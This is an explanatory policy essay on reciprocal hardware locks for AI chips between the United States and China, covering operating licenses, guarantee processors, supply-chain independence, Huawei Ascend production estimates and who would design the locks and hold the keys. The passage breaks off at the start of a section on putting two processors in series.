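# Reciprocal locks on AI chips when the rival builds its own chips

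## What a chip lock is and what makes it reciprocal

A chip lock is a mechanism in or around an AI chip that limits or stops the chip's work unless certain conditions are met, such as having a current digital license or proof that the chip is in an approved country. Locks are reciprocal when two rival states each accept them on their own chips under one agreement, which gives each state some power to restrain the other's AI. The most important pair is the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which is close behind.

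One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most American AI chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. China makes Huawei's Ascend chips through a largely separate domestic supply chain, which complicates almost every part of a deal in which each side locks its chips.

### Why states treat chips as a point of control

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of fairly simple arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single H100 would need over 300 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them, running in parallel at full speed, would need about twelve days. So developers fill data centers with thousands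 of these specialized chips, called AI accelerators, and wire them together.

Large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. Ansari adds that a state can deny chips to a buyer and count the operations the chips perform, neither of which is easy with data or algorithms. Few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

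Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to keep advanced chips from China through export controls. An export control acts at the moment of sale, whereas a lock would keep working for as long as the chip does. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to verify after a sale where a chip went or who is using it.

### How an operating license works

The lock that researchers have described in most detail is the operating license, a digitally signed permission that expires, after which the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one. Licenses use public-key cryptography. An authority signs each license with a private key, and the manufacturer puts the matching public key in every chip. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to forge one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes storing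 the public key in firmware, low-level code that the chip runs only if the manufacturer has signed it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more secure design that hardwires the key into the circuit.

The license is a small file. In the 2024 design, it contains the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, about a week of running at 1.7 gigahertz. An end date can replace the cycle allowance if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists accurate timekeeping among its requirements.

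*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller system in which a guarantee processor checks the licenses. This small security chip sits between the AI chip and the outside world and has access to all the data and instructions that pass between them. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips, and trying to open it erases their secret keys. A license's signature must match the stored public key, and the license must name this particular chip. Its serial number must also be higher than any the chip has used before, so that an owner cannot reuse a license. Alternatively, the chip can generate a fresh random number and accept only a license made for that number. Once a license passes, the chip runs normally while the license's allowance counts down.

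The chip in Petrie's designs stops computing at zero. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for reducing a chip's capacity instead of shutting it down, and Ansari cites a scheme from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest baseline rules to protect chip owners, under which small or known-safe computations could always go ahead.

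The lock uses expiring licenses because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a direct stop command. If the owner blocks new licenses, the chip stops when its last one expires. If licenses last a week, however, a chip can run for up to a week after the authority decides to stop it, and longer if the owner has stockpiled licenses. Very short licenses would reduce this delay, but a broken communications link could then stop chips that nobody meant to stop. In a 2025 design, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days.

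The owner also physically has the chip and can attack it with lasers, voltage spikes or ion beams. In 2025, Petrie proposed scattering thousands of separate security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential function and needing its own license. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the logic next to them. But Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret, billion-dollar project without a state behind it. A reciprocal lock has to withstand a government openly unlocking chips in its possession, which Petrie treats as the more ambitious case.

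### Verification, fixed rules and discretionary shut-off

A license is one of several things a guarantee processor could handle, and they differ in how much power they give to outsiders.

The mildest is verification, in which the owner of a chip proves something about its use to another party. Guarantee processors on many chips could each issue a signed receipt for the work done, and the receipts could be combined into a claim such as "this model took fewer than so many operations to train", with no further detail. Location verification also counts, as long as the authorities only learn where a chip is. It is the subject of *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. A state that agrees to verification can still break its word, but the other side finds out and has to respond by other means.

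Fixed rules go further, because the guarantee processor blocks the forbidden work. It might halt any training run that exceeds an agreed number of operations. The same rules would apply to every chip, so whoever writes them cannot easily single out one company or country. In an international system, changing the rules would need signatures from several states. An owner could also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, voluntarily accepting rules for a fixed period with no way to revoke them early.

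An operating license required for all use of a chip amounts to discretionary shut-off, because the key holder can decline to renew it for any reason, including one unrelated to AI. For many purposes, this is a strong argument for rules instead. But a chip that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no rule checked on the chip can separate the two. A government that learns the user's intent from other sources can act on it only if it has some discretion.

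These distinctions affect how long an agreement lasts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that a state can stop verifying at any moment but cannot rewrite a ruleset that needs other states' signatures. They nevertheless lean towards verification as the more stable choice. If one state secretly found a way to break the locks on its own chips, it could veto any change to the rules and leave everyone else bound by them. They think this danger alone could make rule-based agreements unacceptable to major powers.

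### Export-only, unilateral and reciprocal locks

The same license can serve very different political arrangements, depending on whose chips carry it.

An export-only lock applies to chips that a state sells abroad. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the report from the Washington think tank CNAS that did most to start the policy discussion, proposed a firmware license tied to the terms of an export license. If the buyer passed the chip on to a forbidden customer, the firmware license would lapse. The seller's own data centers would be unaffected. American legislation has so far also been limited to chips abroad, and it has stopped short of requiring a lock. The Chip Security Act would require mechanisms to verify that chips have not been diverted, and the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) covers products exported to, or transferred within,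 foreign countries. In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In a unilateral lock, a state restricts its own chips before its rival does, or without the rival ever doing so. Suppose the US government required every large American data center to renew a Commerce Department license each month. The government could then halt a dangerous training run at home, but China would gain no say in that decision.

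Reciprocal locks give each side a say in whether the other's chips can run. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing through an operating license. American chips would need a current Chinese signature to operate, and Chinese chips would need an American one. Aarne and Petrie do not expect either side to disable the other's chips regularly. The state that is falling behind could instead use its veto as leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

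### The commitment problem

The best argument for a leading state giving a foreign government such leverage comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses. One of his answers is a commitment problem: a state that is about to grow much stronger can offer generous terms today, but it cannot easily make a credible promise to honor them later, when it will be able to demand more. The other state foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

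An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years. Today each would win a war half the time, but from next year on the rising state would win nine times in ten. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year and about a tenth of it in each of the next nine years, because by then it would win only one war in ten. That totals 1.9, so it does better to fight now if its losses would be below 3.1. The rising state cannot fix this with a bigger offer, because it can hand over only this year's prize today, and the declining state needs a way to secure its share of the later years.

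AI could produce a shift of this kind. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which a lead in AI speeds up further AI research until states that have fallen behind can no longer catch up, and they warn that a rival might take destabilizing action to prevent this. The leader's assurances would count for little, because it would have to keep them after it no longer needed anyone's agreement. A foreign-held key is meant to let the rival enforce the agreement even then. The leader hands over the key while the two sides are still fairly close. If the leader later breaks the agreement, the rival withholds its signature, and the locked chips stop working when their licenses run out.

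But the key creates its own commitment problem. Its holder cannot easily promise to use it only for the agreed purpose, and might threaten to shut down data centers over tariffs or a territorial dispute. Ansari sees the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Reciprocity offers some protection, because a state that abuses its key can expect to lose its own chips in return. How much it protects depends on whether both sides would lose something comparable.

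### From export enforcement to flexHEG

Chip locks were first proposed as a tool for one side. CNAS's January 2024 report focused mainly on stopping smuggled chips from working in China and treated international agreements as a later application. It argued that much of the technology already existed. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden such features against a determined attacker.

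During 2024 the emphasis moved towards assurances between states. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out the requirement that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware, which gave flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, their name. An interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), followed in August. A three-part study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came out in April 2025 and supplies most of the vocabulary in use today. CNAS wanted a lock that an exporter could trust, whereas the 2025 study calls for one that both rivals could trust, with an open-source design and an enclosure strong enough to resist a state.

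Ansari's survey of April 2026 puts both embedded off-switches and flexHEG enforcement in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates approval by several governments, the part that makes a lock reciprocal, as speculative, also without a prototype. Some relevant components already exist: Nvidia's H100 has secure boot and keys fused in at manufacture, Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In an undated job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a company developing secure enclosures for AI hardware. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Some researchers have turned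 to methods that need no processor trusted by both sides, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), but these methods can only verify what chips do, not stop them.

Even a finished design would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started when they published, its chips would displace the older ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding components to existing chips would be quicker, but those components would be easier to defeat.

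No state appears to have accepted a foreign-held lock on its own chips. International proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation when Ansari surveyed them, and nobody had worked out in detail how several governments would share the power to disable chips.

Much of this work also assumed that chips would keep coming from a few friendly countries. CNAS said explicitly that only a small number of allies would need to coordinate, because they covered the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. The flexHEG reports are more cautious. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave even a strictly enforced agreement by going back to making unlocked ones. Aarne and Petrie reply that others would have time to react, and they noted in 2025 that no single state yet had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. China is trying to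 build one with Huawei's Ascend line. Withholding a signature stops only chips that contain the lock, so it is unclear how much a lock would constrain a state that can make chips without one.

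## How far each side can make AI chips alone

China already makes AI chips that no American lock could stop, but they are slower than Nvidia's and it makes far fewer of them. Huawei has also depended on memory, machines and even finished silicon from the same countries that supply American chip companies.

Making an AI chip takes several companies. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialized design software. A factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines and cuts each wafer into logic dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. Memory makers stack their own dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory side by side on a densely wired base. People usually call this finished package the chip.

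| Stage | Main suppliers to the United States | Governments that could halt it | Main suppliers to China | China's main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States | Huawei's own tools, Empyrean | Tools for the finest processes |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, Germany, United States | ASML machines already installed; domestic projects | No EUV machines, probably until after 2030 |
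| Logic manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, Huawei's new fabs | Half of TSMC's transistor density, lower yield |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, XMC, foreign stockpiles | Volume; about two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Domestic packaging firms | Yield on large packages |

### The leader's suppliers

The United States controls the design software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA has a German owner but is based in the United States. In 2025 Washington stopped all three from selling to China for about five weeks.

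After that stage, production also depends on other governments. ASML needs a Dutch license to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine outside the European Union. The machine's mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and part of its light source from California, so the German and US governments could also interrupt production of the machines. Cutting off new machines would take effect slowly, because TSMC could keep printing chips on the ones it owns until spare parts ran short.

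A halt at TSMC itself would hurt much sooner. JP Morgan estimates that a TSMC process comparable to SMIC's takes around three months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged chip, according to Tom's Hardware, so new supplies would stop within months. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its leading production and packaging is still in Taiwan.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung. The American firm Micron also makes it but could not replace them. Epoch AI, a research group that has modeled Nvidia's and Huawei's output, assumes that Nvidia alone takes 52% of the global HBM supply in 2026.

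These governments have little reason to stop American chip production, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense. Their cooperation would still matter for a reciprocal lock. If an agreement required a lock in every new American chip, factories in Taiwan would have to build it in.

### What China can make

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces logic dies for them. The US government put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, which cut it off from new versions of American design software. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed replacement software for 14-nanometer and older processes, but the Ascend chips use finer processes.

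SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because ASML has never had permission to sell them to China. SMIC instead prints chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength about 14 times as long, and gets finer lines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China's own advanced lithography machines will arrive before the 2030s, so it expects SMIC to stay at roughly the 5-nanometer level for the rest of the decade.

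SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometer-class process gives substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, and that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished package. Huawei seems to have made the dies in its latest chip smaller to compensate. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the two dies in the newer Ascend 950 are about 400 each. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is much more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of flawless dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With an invented density of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of the smaller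 ones.

The supply of logic dies may no longer limit Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. In its baseline, the Ascend line needs at most 20,000 a month. Huawei has to share SMIC's capacity with other customers, including its Chinese rival Cambricon, but it is also building its own fabs, which The Decoder reports could match or surpass SMIC's capacity. It has also launched a company called SiCarrier to make chipmaking tools.

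Memory is the tighter limit. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. In the same forecast, that rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Huawei has adapted to the shortage by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950DT has fast memory and suits training models and generating answers. The 950PR is for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper, slower memory that CXMT can already make in quantity.

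Whether Huawei keeps to its plans will depend on packaging. The company intends to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the remaining gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger packages have more connections that can fail, and each failed package wastes more money.

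### How many Ascends, and how good they are

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ widely. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites a US Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and figures of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimates 800,000. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis forecast of 805,000.

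Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Huawei was using up dies that TSMC had made, so a count of chips made entirely in China would be much lower than a count of chips shipped. People also mix up dies and chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of a plan for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. McGuire's middle case for 2026 is 1 million chips, and his deliberately generous case is 2 million. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million, against 5.9 million for Nvidia.

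Nvidia's lead in total computing power is much larger than its lead in number of chips. With 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. With 4-bit numbers, which newer chips can also handle, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has the same processing power on paper as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The real gap may be wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and gets more out of each chip.

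In China, Nvidia held about 95% of the market before the export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. Huang has also said that this share dropped to zero. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports forecasts from the research firm TrendForce for the Chinese AI server market in 2026. Domestic chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, are forecast to have 56% of the market, chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves 23%, and foreign suppliers 21%, down from 34% in 2025. These shares depend partly on politics, since Washington restricts what Nvidia may sell and Beijing encourages buyers to choose domestic chips. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

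Huawei has brought forward the release of its Ascend 960 chips. In September 2025 it scheduled the 960 for the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the last quarter of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it moved the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028, and a new model, the 980, is due in 2029.

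The supernode in TechNode's headline links 4,096 Ascend 960s to deliver up to 8 exaflops at 8-bit precision. That is about 2 petaflops per chip, roughly the speed of an H100, which came out about five years earlier. Each supernode also has up to a petabyte of HBM. All the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into Ascends in 2026 would be enough for about 23 of these supernodes.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand even inside China, so it had no plans for a full expansion abroad (凤凰网, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026). Xu also said that, by the company's own data, the market share of its Ascend chips in China had overtaken Nvidia's. He expected global supply and demand to balance around 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China.

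The shortage has already raised prices. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, and that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

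### Is China's chain independent?

For the purposes of a lock agreement, a supply chain is independent if the other side cannot cut off the parts and tools it needs. China's supply chain is not yet independent, but some of its foreign inputs would be harder to cut off than others.

SMIC makes its advanced chips largely on deep ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML. These machines are already in China, and export rules cannot recover them. ASML could stop supplying parts and service, and production would then decline at a rate that depends on how many spare parts SMIC holds and how well Chinese firms can copy them.

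China also has a stockpile of foreign memory, but Huawei is using it up. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends in its estimate for that year, about 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled memory, another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, whose slower memory could come from CXMT. So about a third of the year's Ascends depend on foreign memory, including some of the best ones.

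A third source was TSMC. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis figure of over 2.9 million. Huawei allegedly obtained them through front companies, since export controls barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for it. Each 910C uses two dies, so the supply would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. A teardown of a 910C, China's leading domestic chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies within nine months of its report, while Epoch AI's model projects that they will be used up by the end of 2026.

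Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips outside China. A data center in Malaysia, for instance, could legally buy chips that a Chinese company could not import, then rent them to that company over the internet. The US Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

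The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. To deal with front companies, it gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the existing presumption that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer falls under the controls.

As a side effect, the rule could reduce the share of Chinese labs' computing power that the United States can lock under an agreement. An Nvidia chip that a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia comes from the American side's supply chain, so the United States could require a lock on it. If the lab loses access and moves its work to Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, it will have less computing power for now, but the United States will have no way to put locks on those chips.

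Epoch AI estimates that if China lost access to all foreign memory and had only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would rise to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. That is roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, but a million H100s running together at peak speed could perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, in under three hours. This domestic capacity also affects China's breakout time, the time it would need to regain an important amount of unlocked computing power after leaving an agreement.

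The American supply chain also depends partly on other countries. China could blockade or attack Taiwan, and it refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which go into chips and the machines that make them. But the United States gets far better chips from its partners, and many more of them, than China can make with what it has.

### Whether the gap will last

McGuire, a senior fellow at CFR, argues that Huawei is falling further behind. He compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps from 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei aims to make up for its weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire tested this strategy by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above most public estimates.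 Huawei's total computing power still fell relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% to 2%. Even a hundredfold increase in the number of chips by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

He wrote this to defend export controls, which the Trump administration had just agreed to loosen for Nvidia's H200. But Epoch AI's later and more detailed model gives similar figures. Epoch AI also tests a very optimistic case for China in 2030, in which memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. In that case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei itself has said that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time.

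People who think the gap is closing tend to look at whole systems. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, says the "effective gap is narrowing" through advanced packaging, optical networks and better coordination of software and hardware. Huawei's new SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei says its networking makes up for each chip's weakness.

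That is plausible for some work. Many current models consist of specialized parts called experts, only a few of which handle any given piece of text, and spreading the experts over thousands of chips reduces the load on each chip. But Epoch AI points out that every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, whereas traffic between distant chips in a SuperPoD shares connections that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

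Huawei's software may also be improving. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, said in the interview published by 凤凰网 that the software gap had shrunk greatly over the previous 18 months. DeepSeek may test this in 2027, when it plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s, according to DIGITIMES (2026). In September 2026, though, leading Chinese labs were still training largely on Nvidia chips and using domestic ones to run the finished models.

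China has the most room to catch up in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, which offsets much of China's gain.

The evidence that the gap in total computing power will last until 2030 seems strong enough to me to withstand most of these objections, because even the optimistic cases leave Huawei far behind. Whether China can train a leading model entirely on Ascends is much less certain. A successful V5 would show that it can, even if Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

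### Who can stop production and who can see it

The foreign suppliers that make the American chain vulnerable also make it easier to observe. TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for Nvidia, the memory makers know how many HBM stacks they have shipped, and ASML knows where it installed its machines. If Washington secretly ordered a large batch of unlocked chips, people in Taiwan and South Korea would have to help make them, and their governments could block the work or tell others about it.

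China might not find this very reassuring, since the witnesses would be partners of the United States, including Taiwan. The Ascend dies that TSMC made also show that a manufacturer can count its wafers accurately and still be wrong about who will use them.

China's chip supply chain is weaker, but one government has authority over almost all of it. Beijing could order Huawei, SMIC and CXMT to leave locks out of some of their chips, and no foreign company would need to take part. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since they could not agree even on ordinary commercial production in 2025, with estimates ranging from 200,000 chips for all of China to four times as many for Huawei alone.

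Outsiders may find it even harder to estimate Huawei's Ascend output in future. Their estimates rely partly on what they know about the foreign memory and TSMC dies that Huawei bought. As Huawei replaces these with Chinese parts, the United States will lose that information and the power to cut off the supply.

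## Choosing who designs the locks and who holds the keys

A reciprocal lock has to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat. Washington needs to know that Huawei cannot bypass the locks on its Ascend chips, and Beijing needs to know the same about Nvidia. Each also needs to know that its rival has not hidden a way to disable chips when the agreed rules don't allow it. These assurances depend largely on who designs and builds the lock. Who holds the signing keys matters most when relations between the two governments break down.

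Aarne and Petrie describe four ways to reach a design that both blocs could trust. The blocs could approve an existing design, develop a new one jointly, put one guarantee processor from each bloc in series, or build the secure enclosures for each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology and replace it later.

### Where the lock goes

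Nvidia could design a guarantee processor into the logic die itself, which TSMC would manufacture. A packaging plant could instead mount the processor beside the die as a separate chip. A server maker could add it to the circuit board, for instance in place of the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the data center. The quickest option is a firmware update, which can add a simple lock to chips already in use.

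Adding the lock at an early stage makes it stronger but requires more from the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and chipmakers would have to help and share confidential designs. Adding a guarantee processor to a network card is easier. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's large racks, and a processor on the card can treat the AI chip as a black box, checking only what goes in and out.

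Adding locks at a later stage of production leaves more time to divert chips before they have them. If the lock is part of the die, it is on the mask, the template the fab prints from, so every die has one. If a server factory adds the lock, SMIC makes Ascend dies without one, and Beijing could divert some of them on the way to the factory. The United States therefore has a strong reason to want the Ascend's lock on the die. But American inspectors would then have to see most of Huawei's and SMIC's work.

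### Approving an existing design

Nvidia's chips already contain much of what a basic lock needs. Each reportedly has 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which run a controller with access to everything on the chip, including its memory. Nvidia could sign new firmware that makes the controller require an operating license. Huawei would have to write equivalent firmware for its Ascend chips.

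Chinese reviewers would work with Nvidia's engineers to read the firmware and the design of the processors that run it, and American reviewers would do the same at Huawei. Nobody would have to enter a fab. The reviews would still expose valuable secrets, and the reviewers would struggle to confirm that the firmware behaves as intended on a chip whose other circuits they cannot see.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that a commercial design would be good enough. Chip companies hurry products to market, and they plan for weaker attackers than a rival state. Their security features are also so closely tied to the rest of the chip that Huawei could not simply copy Nvidia's, so each side would have to evaluate a different lock. In a known attack on some existing locks, the attacker disturbs the voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks a firmware signature, which can make it run unsigned firmware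 unless the chip has protections against this.

Open-source components, such as the OpenTitan security chip, would avoid some of these problems. But reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw even in a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Chinese reviewers would have this in mind when they read American code.

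### Designing a new lock together

In a joint project, engineers from both blocs would have to justify every choice to one another, which makes it harder to hide a weakness. American and Soviet technical teams set a precedent in nuclear arms control by creating and testing verification equipment together. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. Aarne and Petrie think the secure enclosure most needs a new design, because mathematical proofs can establish that code or circuit logic is correct but are much less useful for a casing and its sensors.

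The two sides would still have to decide where to make the lock. TSMC and SMIC use different manufacturing processes, so a jointly designed guarantee processor on the main die would need two different physical layouts. China would want to watch TSMC manufacture its version, and the United States would want to watch SMIC do the same.

Harack and colleagues expect companies and governments to resist this intensely, because observers could learn the trade secrets that keep TSMC and Nvidia ahead. American observers would also learn SMIC's yield, its output, and which foreign machines and spare parts it relies on most. Knowing those dependencies would help anyone drafting the next round of export controls.

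A separate guarantee processor would reveal much less. It could be a small chip made on an older manufacturing process, which would also be easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues write that no known method can image an advanced chip without destroying it, but that much simpler chips with larger features can be imaged reliably. But an older process limits what the processor can do. Checking a license takes very little computing, but Petrie and Aarne also want the processor to recompute samples of the AI chip's work, which could take about 1/192 of the power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

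Both sides could watch a dedicated factory make these processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest having a representative of each major bloc on site at all times, along with machines that can't make any other design without an inspector's authorization. The finished processors would go to the factories that assemble Nvidia and Ascend boards, where inspectors would watch workers install them. On the Chinese side, the inspectors would thereby learn how many Ascend boards left the factory.

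### Putting two processors in series

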